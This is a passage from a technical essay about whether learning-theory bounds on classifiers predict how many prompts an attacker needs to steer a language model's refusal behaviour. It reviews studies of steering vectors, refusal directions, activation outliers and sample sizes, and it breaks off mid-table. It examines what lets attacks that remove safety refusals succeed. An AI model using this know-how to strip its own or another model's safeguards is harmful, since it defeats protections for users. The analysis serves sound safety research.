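Machine-learning researchers have argued for years about the same weakness in a larger setting. A uniform bound, such as a VC or Rademacher bound, holds for every rule in a class at once. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) traces the dispute to a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that neural networks could memorise datasets with random labels and reach zero training error. A uniform bound over all the functions such a network can compute must also cover those that only memorise, so it can become too loose to distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised noise. Researchers have since found that quantum neural networks with few parameters can also memorise random labels.

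A linear classifier on 4,096 coordinates can also memorise random labels for 256 prompts, by Cover's theorem. The attacker's problem is far simpler than training a deep network, but uniform bounds are uninformative in both cases because the model can fit random labels.

Researchers disagree about how far the failure extends, and much of the discussion concerns a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and Kolter. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) says they proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set of networks, chosen without looking at the data, must be vacuous in deep learning. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) says only that they argued uniform convergence is insufficient, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) limits the problem to "some cases". *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization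 in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) adds that such bounds can behave perversely as the sample grows. The narrower wording is safer, because the reason the survey gives is that these fixed sets contain networks that memorise noise, and this does not apply to a set without such networks. Large-margin linear classifiers are one such set, and uniform bounds for them can be informative.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes VC theory as correct but often too coarse for deep learning. According to the monograph, the theory explains why classes with a low VC dimension are learnable and why larger capacity requires more samples. It does not explain, among other things, why large networks generalise on natural data or why margins often track test error better than parameter count does.

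Informative bounds for deep networks exist. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), which seeks tight bounds based on the quality of a network's representations, cites non-vacuous bounds from 2019 that rely on compression and others from 2025 that leave the trained model unmodified. It also cites a position paper that calls many measures of generalisation fragile. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* offers a different account, in which a network can fit noise harmlessly if the noise lies in directions that don't affect its predictions on test data. On that account, extra dimensions could absorb noise harmlessly, whereas a capacity bound loosens with every added dimension.

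Several of the newer measures depend on the training labels. *Optimal Rates* describes one, for very wide networks, whose formula includes the labels and helps distinguish true labels from random ones. *When Quantum Meets AI* reports that margin-based measures, which also depend on the labels, are among the strongest predictors of how well a deep network generalises. Shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among an attacker's 256 prompts would generally change both kinds of measure, but not L√(D/N).

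## Is learning to classify a concept the same as gaining control over behaviour?

Capacity bounds concern how often a classifier labels new activations correctly, but a steering attack succeeds only if the model's output changes. The labels "harmful" and "harmless" don't record how later layers respond to an altered activation, so an attacker can't tell from a bound on classification error whether steering will work.

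### Separating without steering, and steering without separating

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Two happy prompts produce (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and two unhappy prompts produce (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Suppose also that later layers ignore the first coordinate and produce a cheerful reply only if the second is above 1. The first coordinate separates the two sets perfectly, and the difference in means is (2, 0). But neither adding a multiple of this vector nor removing its direction changes the second coordinate, so the replies stay the same.

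The vector (0, 2) has the opposite properties. The second coordinate takes the same values in both sets, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate does no better than chance. Adding (0, 2) raises this coordinate to 2.5 or 1.5, and all four replies become cheerful.

Adding a small push αv to a real model's activations changes an output score by roughly α(g · v), where g is the score's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The labelled activations determine v, while the later layers determine g. The generalisation theorem doesn't involve g, so it allows v to be perpendicular to g, which leaves the score almost unchanged, or to point partly against g, which lowers the score.

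Length is another difference. Doubling a linear classifier's weights and constant leaves every label unchanged, but doubling a steering vector doubles the push.

Trained models are usually less extreme than this example, and behaviours whose activations separate cleanly tend to be easier to steer. The question is how often classification succeeds where steering fails, or the reverse.

### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

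Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, tested this in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They used five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans) and myopia (preferring immediate rewards). They mostly steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens and add it to the residual stream.

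For each head, they computed a difference in means from multiple-choice answers. They kept only vectors that detected the concept well, which in most cases meant that a random example with the concept scored higher along the vector than a random example without it at least 85% of the time. They then steered one head at a time at more than 40 strengths, discarding any strength that damaged the model's answers.

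Some vectors consistently had the opposite of the expected effect. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen ranked examples correctly 97% of the time, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as α rose. Torop and colleagues call these inverted steering vectors. They selected three for each combination of model and concept, which shows that inversion is widespread but not how common it is. A full count for Gemma, across all five concepts, gives a better idea:

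| Gemma 3 12B | Attention heads | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that detect the concept | 529 | 91 |
| Strong effect in the expected direction | 95 | 13 |
| Strong effect in the opposite direction | 85 | 4 |
| Neither | 349 | 74 |

Here a strong effect means that the behaviour score changes by at least 0.1 and rises or falls almost steadily with α. Nearly half of the attention-head vectors with strong effects were inverted. Inversion was rarer and weaker in the residual stream, where none of the four inverted vectors reached an effect of 0.3, while nine of the 13 regular ones did. Since the attacks discussed here act on the residual stream, inversion is probably a minor obstacle to them. The last row matters more, because it shows that 74 of the 91 residual-stream vectors detected a concept without having a strong, steady effect in either direction. Some of them may have had weaker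 effects, and the count covers only one model.

An inverted vector still gives control once its sign is reversed, but detection accuracy doesn't show which vectors need reversing. Torop and colleagues found that regular vectors tended to push the outputs of later heads towards the concept, while inverted vectors tended to push them away. The average push had the right sign for 82% of the 90 vectors they selected. In 27 of 30 experiments, using the average push to choose signs improved an established method that steers many heads at once.

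Their finite-sample theorem covers the measurement behind this test. For each question, they project a later head's output onto that head's own difference-in-means vector, with and without steering. The inner-product response is

κ = (average change in the projection) / (standard deviation of the unsteered projection)

With enough independent questions, the theorem guarantees that the estimate of κ is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of questions required grows in proportion to 1/ε². The proof assumes that the projection and its change are bounded, and that the projection varies by at least some minimum amount. It also fixes the heads, the vector and α in advance, so there is no search through a hypothesis class and the theorem needs no capacity term. But κ describes a change inside the model, and the theorem doesn't bound how much the model's behaviour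 changes.

It also asks for more data than the experiments used. One of its conditions is

n ≥ 200 × (B⁴/v₀²) × ln(8/δ)

where B is an upper limit on the size of the projection and v₀ is a lower limit on its variance. A variance can't exceed B², so B⁴/v₀² is at least 1, and 95% confidence always takes more than 1,000 questions. The largest question set in the paper has 641. The measurement worked well at sample sizes for which the theorem offers no guarantee.

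### The direction of greatest variance

Teo and colleagues plot activations from emotion prompts along the two directions of greatest variance. These directions may not steer behaviour. Im and Li illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector, v\*. The difference in means recovers v\* exactly. But if the activations vary widely in another direction for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, the direction of greatest variance follows that spread and can be nearly perpendicular to v\*.

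Im and Li saw a similar pattern in a Llama chat model's activations for corrigibility, and the effect on steering was large. In their multiple-choice test of refusal, adding the difference in means gave the refusing answer an average probability of 88%, and subtracting it gave 23%. The direction of greatest variance gave 65% and 64%, so it made almost no difference whether the direction was added or subtracted. A trained classifier's weights gave 79% and 49%. In the corrigibility data, the classifier's direction was similar to the difference in means, but its vector was much shorter. That may explain part of its weaker effect, although they tuned the steering strength for each method within a limited range.

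These results partly support the link between detection and control, since the direction of greatest variance also separated the corrigibility examples poorly. Another test weakens the case for it. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer that showed the behaviour, adding the difference in means made that answer less likely for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Adding v always increases an activation's dot product with v, so a classifier based on v would place these activations even further on the positive side, although the model had become less likely to choose the answer that showed the behaviour.

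### More than one right answer

Learning theory usually compares a learner's rule with the best one in its class. An attacker doesn't need the best vector, or any particular one. In the two-dimensional example, (5, 2) and (−3, 2) have the same effect as (0, 2), because later layers ignore the first coordinate.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in real models, where many geometrically distinct vectors produced the same behaviour and testing them on varied prompts didn't single one out. A natural explanation is that the vectors differ in directions that later layers ignore. The paper's results support this but don't prove it.

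Refusal is a good test case because Arditi and colleagues described it as depending on a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Different samples from one category gave nearly the same direction, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences. However, the categories differ in topic, so the directions may partly reflect subject matter.

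They then added each direction while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Two of these directions, one for incomplete requests and one for harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, are almost perpendicular to each other. The wording of the refusals still differed between directions. For example, a direction learned from requests that treated the model as a person led to refusals stressing that the model was not human.

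These effects differ more than Joad and colleagues suggest when they call them "nearly identical". Any two directions look alike once a model refuses almost everything, but at moderate strengths the safety-related directions increased refusals faster than the others. The direction for incomplete requests also worked less well outside Gemma, raising refusals of harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama and leaving them at 50% in Qwen.

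The similarity also applies only to adding a direction, which makes a model refuse more. An attacker wants it to refuse less, and removing the eleven directions had very unequal effects. The experiment shows that several distinct directions can control refusal, but not that they would all work equally well for an attacker.

The choice of prompts also affects the steering vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model. The prompt types differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven types increased the model's preference for the target behaviour on average, and none was consistently best.

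Vectors from different prompt types tended to steer the same behaviours well, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Across single questions, the correlations were much weaker and some were negative, so two vectors with the same average performance can succeed on different questions. Steering also moved the model's preference the wrong way on about a third of questions.

An attacker's task can be easier than learning theory suggests because more than one direction may work. Even if 50 prompts were provably too few to identify one particular direction, an attack with 50 prompts could still succeed by finding another. The capacity argument lacks a lower bound, and to rule out such an attack, that bound would have to cover every direction that works.

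### Activations that no prompt produces

The generalisation theorem also requires new examples to come from the same source as the training examples. An attacker's training examples are activations that a model computes from prompts. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), steering produces activations that the model doesn't compute from any prompt. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. The function from prompts to activations isn't surjective, because the possible prompts form a list, possibly an endless one, while the activation space is continuous.

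Their main theorem concerns a difference-in-means vector v computed from at least two prompts in each set. If the model's initial parameters are random, then for any two different prompts s and s′, the probability is zero that a steered activation from s exactly equals an unsteered activation from s′ at the same layer, whatever their token positions. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair produces a match is also zero.

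The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The model uses smooth activation functions of a kind called real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Common choices such as GELU qualify.
- The initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. To extend the result to trained models, the authors rely on earlier work showing that training for a finite number of steps keeps different prompts' activations distinct.
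- The prompts used to compute v are not all the same length, and the prompts in each set don't all share the same token at any position.

In the proof, the squared distance between the steered and unsteered activations is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. The authors rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. Randomly drawn parameters therefore have zero probability of making the two activations match. The authors also prove that if someone chooses a steering vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

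Exact equality is a demanding standard, though. The theorem still allows steered activations to lie very close to natural ones, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction but has fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues leave both issues to future work.

Their experiments give some evidence about how far steered activations are from the activations that prompts produce. On three models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, they ran an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations one token at a time. The algorithm recovered every prompt from natural activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close enough. When they instead chose the nearest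 token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if unsteered. The algorithm only considers prompts of the original length, so longer prompts could still come closer.

The generalisation theorem bounds a classifier's true error under P, the distribution of activations that prompts produce. If steered activations have probability zero under P, what happens at those points doesn't affect the true error, even if they are close to activations that prompts produce. In principle, two models could compute identical activations and outputs for every prompt but respond differently to steering. An attacker's classifier would have the same training error, true error and capacity bound in both models, yet the attack could succeed in one and fail in the other.

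The theorem covers adding a fixed vector, not removing a direction. But directional ablation makes every activation's dot product with v̂ exactly zero, which would be true of a natural activation only by coincidence.

If a push is small enough, the later layers' response to natural activations is a good guide to their response to steered ones, because these layers are continuous functions and their output changes only slightly. But attacks need a push large enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Even at that size, adding αv changes the classifier's output, w · x + b, by exactly α(w · v). There is no such formula for the later layers' response, and a guarantee about labels on natural activations does not cover it.

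## What happens to the bound when activations are not Gaussian?

Teo and colleagues assumed that activations are normally distributed so that they could bring the hidden dimension into their bound. Activations in trained language models are not normally distributed, and some are very far from it. This damages the bound less than one might expect, because its proof makes little use of normality and relies much more on an assumption about how large activations are.

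### Three assumptions in one

The proof models activations with a standard normal distribution, so it assumes that each coordinate has a bell-shaped distribution, that activations vary equally in every direction, and that their average is the zero vector.

These assumptions can fail separately. Suppose each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The coordinates are not Gaussian, but each has mean zero and variance 1. Every activation has length √D, so Theorem 1 gives a limit of exactly L√(D/N). Now suppose instead that each coordinate is normal with mean zero and variance 0.01. These activations are Gaussian, but the limit is only a tenth of L√(D/N).

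### The trace form of the bound

A more general bound has a shorter proof. Theorem 1 limits the complexity on a given sample to L‖X‖_F / N, so the average complexity is at most L/N times the average of ‖X‖_F. The graph of the square root bends downwards, and for such functions Jensen's inequality puts the average of the function at or below the function of the average:

average of ‖X‖_F ≤ √( average of ‖X‖_F² )

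The right-hand side is easy to compute, because ‖X‖_F² is the sum of the N squared lengths. Let m be the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix, which has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal. A squared coordinate averages its variance plus the square of its mean. Adding up the coordinates gives an average squared length of tr Σ + ‖m‖², where tr Σ, the trace, is the sum of the D variances. The bound is therefore

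average Rad(F) ≤ L √( (tr Σ + ‖m‖²) / N )

The bound holds for any distribution with finite means and variances. When each of the D coordinates has mean zero and variance one, the trace is D and the formula becomes L√(D/N). *CORE-STACK+* (2026), a paper on combining the predictions of several models, also states its bound with a trace. It then scales the predictions to unit variance, so each one adds exactly 1 to the trace, and the number of predictions appears in the bound because of this scaling.

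The trace form also shows how the limit changes when prompts fall into two clusters, as harmful and harmless prompts may. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) splits the scatter of a class around a common centre into the covariance within the class and a term for the distance of its mean from the centre. For two classes of equal size, the distance term adds a quarter of the squared distance between the class means to the overall trace. Suppose the trace within each class is 4,096, N is 256 and L is 1. If both class means are at zero, the limit is 4. Moving them 64 apart, with the centre still at zero, adds 1,024 to the trace and raises the limit to 4.47. So if nothing else changes, a model that separates the two classes more widely has a higher complexity limit, even though its classes are easier to tell apart.

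### The same D with very different bounds

The next table keeps D at 4,096, N at 256 and L at 1, and varies everything else. Effective dimension in the table is the participation ratio: add up the variances along the principal components, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared variances. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses this ratio on text embeddings, notes that it equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and D if the variance is equal in every direction.

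For the falling spectrum, the k-th largest variance is proportional to 1/k^1.2. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 for Llama models, although it measured activations inside the feed-forward layers, not the residual stream.

| Activations with 4,096 coordinates | tr Σ + ‖m‖² | Effective dimension | Limit on complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variances 1, mean zero | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4.0 |
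| Variances 1/k^1.2, mean zero | 4.6 | 16 | 0.13 |
| The same spectrum, scaled up to a trace of 4,096 | 4,096 | 16 | 4.0 |
| One variance of 1,000,000, the rest 1, mean zero | 1,004,095 | 1.01 | 62.6 |
| One coordinate fixed at 1,000, the rest with variance 1 and mean zero | 1,004,095 | 4,095 | 62.6 |

Replacing D with the effective dimension doesn't repair the published bound, because the limit depends on the total variance and the mean, while the effective dimension depends on how evenly the variance is spread. The table shows that when the effective dimension falls from 4,096 to 16 and the trace stays the same, the limit remains 4.0. One very large variance cuts the effective dimension to about 1 and raises the limit almost sixteenfold.

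In the last row, the large coordinate never varies, so it carries no information about any prompt. It still raises the limit because the functions w · x have no constant term to cancel it. Subtracting the mean from every activation would bring the limit back to 4.0. A difference in means already cancels a shared offset.

The limit also grows more slowly with model width when the spectrum falls. Going from 896 to 4,096 coordinates more than doubles the limit if the variances are equal, but raises it by only about 4% if they are 1/k^1.2, because the added variances are very small.

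### Units and normalisation layers

Rescaling every activation changes the limit without making the attack easier or harder. If activations become ten times as large, weights one tenth as long give the same outputs, and dividing L by ten restores the old limit. Comparing two models by this bound therefore requires a reason to give both the same L, and the published argument doesn't include one. The margin bound doesn't have this problem because it depends on the ratio R/ρ, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

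The published formula appears to hold for non-Gaussian activations if they are normalised. Many transformers apply RMS normalisation to a copy of the residual stream before a layer uses it. This divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, so the result has length √D before any learned scaling. If an attacker recorded activations at that point, ‖X‖_F would be √(ND) for every sample, and Theorem 1 would give L√(D/N) for any distribution.

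However, the length √D is a convention. A designer could make the normalised vectors one unit long and multiply the weights that follow by √D. The model would compute the same outputs, but the limit would be L/√N, with no D in it. The limit therefore cannot explain why the model is easy to attack, because rescaling changes it without changing the model's behaviour.

Limiting the size of the classifier's outputs, rather than the length of its weights, gives a bound that depends on D whatever units are used. A lemma in *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments* (2026) gives an upper bound of r√(k/N) on the complexity of functions that lie in a k-dimensional linear space and have a root-mean-square output of at most r. For linear functions of activations with some variance in every direction, k is D, however unequal the variances are. This is a better foundation for a dimension-based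 argument than normality, but it also allows classifiers with very large weights. In a direction where activations have a standard deviation of 0.01, a classifier could have a weight of 100r, whereas a difference in means does not tend to favour such directions.

The choice of units also matters for the proposed defences. Deleting coordinates of equal variance lowers the complexity limit in proportion to √D, so going from 4,096 coordinates to 64 divides it by eight. But one of the two defences uses a random projection instead. With its usual scaling, a random projection preserves squared lengths on average, so the projected vectors have about the same ‖X‖_F as the originals. Theorem 1 then gives about the same limit in 64 dimensions as in 4,096, so a lower limit would not explain why that defence works, if it does.

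### Outliers in trained models

Real activations can be far from normally distributed. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the inputs to linear layers in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the crest factor, which is a vector's largest absolute coordinate divided by the root mean square of all its coordinates. A normal vector of the same width has a crest factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the measured averages ran from 7.5 to 47.2. The highest came from an input with 9,216 coordinates in a small Gemma model, and a vector with that crest factor has 24% of its squared length in a single coordinate. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution, reached 1,138.

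They then rotated these inputs with a matrix that mixes all the coordinates. For all but one input, which they could rotate only in blocks, the crest factors fell to between 3.5 and 3.9 and the excess kurtosis fell almost to zero. The same activations can therefore look far from Gaussian or nearly Gaussian, depending on the axes, but Theorem 1 gives the same bound in both cases because rotation preserves length. Sathyanarayanan and Xu add that they examined only single coordinates, which doesn't show that the rotated vectors are jointly normal.

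Without rotation, activations have heavy tails, even though each is a sum of many contributions and such sums are often roughly normal. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) attributes this to residual connections. Mixing many coordinates with random weights averages heavy tails away, but a residual connection adds the old coordinate back unmixed, so its outliers survive. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the most extreme values to a single layer in each model, from which the residual stream carries them forward.

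Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 27 versions of open models from eight families. In 22 of the 24 models in their main set, the largest value was in the residual stream. Twenty of the 24 had at least one coordinate that exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median coordinate of the same activation. In Qwen3-8B, one coordinate reached 17,664 in an activation with a median of 3.14. The square of that coordinate is about 312 million, while the squares of 4,096 coordinates of median size would add up to about 40,000.

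These peaks don't consistently grow with model size. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters peaked at about 3,000, 1,700 and 158,000, respectively. Qwen3.5 models stayed roughly between 100 and 1,000, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached nearly 700,000. In the Ling-mini family, the peak rose from 7,648 to 10,240 over four stages of training, with no change in architecture. Because the bound depends on the size of activations, differences like these can easily outweigh the factor of 2.1 that the published formula predicts between D = 896 and D = 4,096.

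Whether massive activations affect an attacker's data depends on which tokens the attacker records. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found them mainly at the marker that begins the text, where activation lengths jumped by factors of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. They also proved that one such token forces most of the variation across a text into a single direction. But a transformer that reads from left to right computes the same activation for the opening marker whatever follows it, so across prompts that activation has a huge mean and no variance, like the last row of the table above. An attacker who records only the final token of each prompt would usually avoid massive activations.

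### Unequal variances and effective dimension

Leaving out massive activations doesn't make the remaining variances equal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) collected activations for words in running text and counted how many principal components were needed to account for a given share of the variance:

| Model | D | Middle layer: 50% / 90% of variance | Last layer: 50% / 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
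| Equal variances, for comparison | 4,096 | 2,048 / 3,687 | 2,048 / 3,687 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 1 / 1 | 118 / 914 |

Three of these models have the same D. In the middle layer, capturing 90% of the variance takes more than 2,000 directions in two of them but only one direction in the third, Pythia. A few words with massive activations would be enough to cause Pythia's result. In the last layer, capturing half the variance takes 118 directions in GPT-2-XL and only 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama's activations have more than twice as many coordinates.

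Guda found no relationship between width and effective dimension in models with a D of 2,880 to 8,192. For each prompt, he took the activation at the final token and removed its component along the direction of the model's predicted next token. He then measured participation ratios for the directions with the most variance and for the remainder. On 224 prompts with one-word answers, the highest-variance directions had a participation ratio of about 4 in ten instruction-tuned models, with no significant correlation with D. The remainder's ratio ranged from 33 to 65. It was 36 and 43 in the two widest models, and 48 and 65 in the two narrowest. Guda also cites an earlier study of OPT models, which found an intrinsic dimension of around 10 at widths from 1,024 to 4,096.

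The prompts partly determine these numbers. With 224 prompts, activations can't vary in more than 223 directions around their mean, whatever D is. When Guda switched to 96 varied story openings, the average for the top group rose from about 4 to about 14, but was again unrelated to width.

Guda's figures are in the tens and the counts from *Model Internal Sleuthing* are often in the hundreds or thousands, but they don't necessarily conflict. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest variances, while the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the variance also depends on the many small ones. The 1/k^1.2 spectrum has a participation ratio of 16, but it takes about 560 directions to account for 90% of its variance.

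The imbalance can be even greater inside the layers. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) calculated a participation ratio from the squared size of each coordinate in the feed-forward layers. In an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model, the ratio fell below 5% of the width by about the tenth layer.

### Where the shape of the distribution matters

The trace form bounds an average over samples, which can be far from the value for a typical sample when activations have heavy tails. Suppose activations normally have length 64, but one in 10,000 is 1,000 times longer. About 97.5% of samples of 256 activations contain no long ones, and Theorem 1 gives these samples a limit of 4L. A sample with one long activation has a limit of about 250L. The average limit over all samples is about 10L, but the trace form gives 40L because it squares the lengths, which gives the rare long activations more weight.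 With standard normal activations, all these figures would be close to 4L. They would also be close to each other under any other distribution where activations have similar lengths, which Guda reports was the case in the models he tested.

The same problem affects guarantees that hold with high probability. *Mathematics of Data Science* derives them from McDiarmid's inequality, which applies when changing one example can't change the result much. Error rates always meet this condition, so the confidence term in the generalisation theorem holds for any distribution of activations. But replacing one activation can change the complexity of the linear functions by up to 2LR/N, where R is the greatest activation length. With 256 prompts, that is 0.5L if R is 64 and 500L if R is 64,000. Margin bounds also contain R, so they have the same weakness.

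Dependence between prompts causes a different failure. The trace form holds even if the prompts are related, because its proof needs only the random signs to be independent, but the generalisation theorem needs independent examples. Suppose an attacker writes 16 versions of each of 16 requests, and all the versions of a request produce the same activation, with length 64. Theorem 1 gives a limit of 4L for the 256 prompts, the same as for 256 unrelated ones. But the attacker has only 16 independent examples, for which the limit is 16L. Guda's 224 prompts have a similar structure, with 16 versions of each of 14 questions, and he found that prompts about the same question tended to cluster.

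Clustering can also give an attacker the wrong direction. Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors for ten concepts from two equal-sized sets of examples. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one cluster of topics. With the skewed set, a vector based on differences between averages pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%. Because both sets had the same number of examples, the bound could differ between them only through the size of the activations, which doesn't explain why the vector failed.

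Finally, any argument that treats all directions as alike, including the claim that removing dimensions lowers the complexity in proportion to √D, depends on equal variances. When the variances differ, the number of dimensions removed is not enough to predict the effect on the bound, because it also matters which dimensions they are. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with the mean subtracted, removing the 240 directions with the most variance halves the trace and lowers the limit by 29%, while removing the 2,045 directions with the least variance lowers the limit by only 5%. If all the variances were equal, the figures would be 3% and 29%.

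Directions also differ in their effects on the model. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculated how small changes at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B carry through to the last, and found that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive. In another experiment by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, coarsely rounding the residual stream at one layer almost completely destroyed models' ability to continue a repeated sequence, while Gaussian noise of the same size in every coordinate left about 68% of that ability intact. For a steering attack too, neither the length of the push nor the number of dimensions it could have pointed in is enough to predict its effect.

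## How many examples does it take to find a working direction?

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, worst-case lower bounds are about 1,280 examples, and the common upper bound is about seven million. In experiments on real models, researchers usually need between ten and 150 examples, but some count prompts until the steering vector stops changing, and others until the model's behaviour changes.

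A steering vector can work before its direction has stabilised. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked in GPT-2-XL although it came from a single pair of prompts, and another pair might have given quite a different vector. A vector can also stabilise, as examples are added, in a direction that has almost no effect on behaviour.

### When the vector stops changing

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun tested how many prompt pairs a difference-in-means vector needs to become stable in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun averaged the differences in layer 13 activations across 500 matched pairs of prompts to get a reference vector. Braun then computed vectors from random samples of 15, 30, 45 and so on up to 150 of those pairs, with 25 trials at each size, and measured their cosine similarity with the reference. For most behaviours,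 the average similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable vector.

A cosine similarity of 0.9 is high, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. But it still corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. A unit vector at that angle has a component of 0.9 along the reference direction and 0.44 perpendicular to it. At a similarity of 0.95, the perpendicular component is still 0.31.

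Braun's figures are also somewhat too high, because the 500 reference pairs include the pairs in each sample. Even if the differences were pure noise with no shared direction, a sample of 100 pairs would score about 0.45 against a reference that contained it. If each difference is a shared vector plus independent noise, a score of 0.90 with 100 pairs would drop to about 0.85 against 500 fresh pairs, and a score of 0.95 with 150 pairs to about 0.91.

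In Braun's second run, which used samples of 10 to 100 pairs, the curves for the behaviours that were easiest to steer generally settled first. This comparison was by eye, from a plot coloured by ease of steering, without a statistical test. The pattern fits another result in the thesis, that the differences from individual pairs point in more similar directions when a behaviour is easy to steer.

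Joad and colleagues used a much larger reference, a refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B computed from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered. They then drew 100 subsets with 32 prompts of each kind. The directions from these subsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference, and the lowest was 0.90. (A summary table in the same paper gives an average of 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.) The overlap between each subset and the reference data hardly affects these similarities, because each subset is less than half a percent of that data.

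They report even closer agreement between samples from a single category of refusal, with averages of 0.97 to 0.99. But some of those samples must overlap heavily. The hate-speech category has only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14.

A stable direction can still be specific to one source of prompts. When Joad and colleagues built the reference from XSTest, a separate dataset for detecting excessive refusal, the average similarity fell to 0.70. Adding prompts from the original source would probably not raise it, because directions from that source had already stabilized.

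The contrast between the two sets of prompts matters too. Joad and colleagues computed directions by contrasting harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. These directions were almost perpendicular to the main reference, with an average similarity of 0.10. The subsets of 32 therefore seem to recover a contrast between harmful and harmless requests more than a general refusal direction.

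### When the behaviour changes

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the number of multiple-choice questions they used to build steering vectors for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Their targets included honesty, power-seeking, political bias and five personality traits. They counted how often the steered model chose the answer that showed the target behaviour on new questions from the same dataset. Vectors from 160 examples did almost exactly as well as those from 800.

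They tried smaller samples, with sizes from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), to find where the gains stopped. They put the point of diminishing returns at about 80 examples in one passage and about 100 in others. The estimate is coarse because they tested 55 and 89 but nothing in between. It is also an average over behaviours that responded very differently, so some may need far fewer examples and others more.

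Additional examples began to help less at about the same sample size in both models, although the larger model has twice the hidden dimension, D. If the number of examples needed grew in proportion to D, it would have doubled. The sample sizes tested were too widely spaced to rule out a smaller difference, but this result doesn't suggest that a wider model needs many more examples, or many fewer.

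Hao and colleagues also built vectors from a single pair of general descriptions, such as one about maximising control and one about deferring to humans. These vectors worked poorly on the multiple-choice questions, though somewhat better in the larger model. This comparison uses fewer examples but also a different kind of example, since the descriptions differ in kind from the test questions.

Small samples also harmed the models' other abilities more. Hao and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at one fixed steering strength. The table gives the average change in score relative to the unsteered model.

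| Examples used for the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
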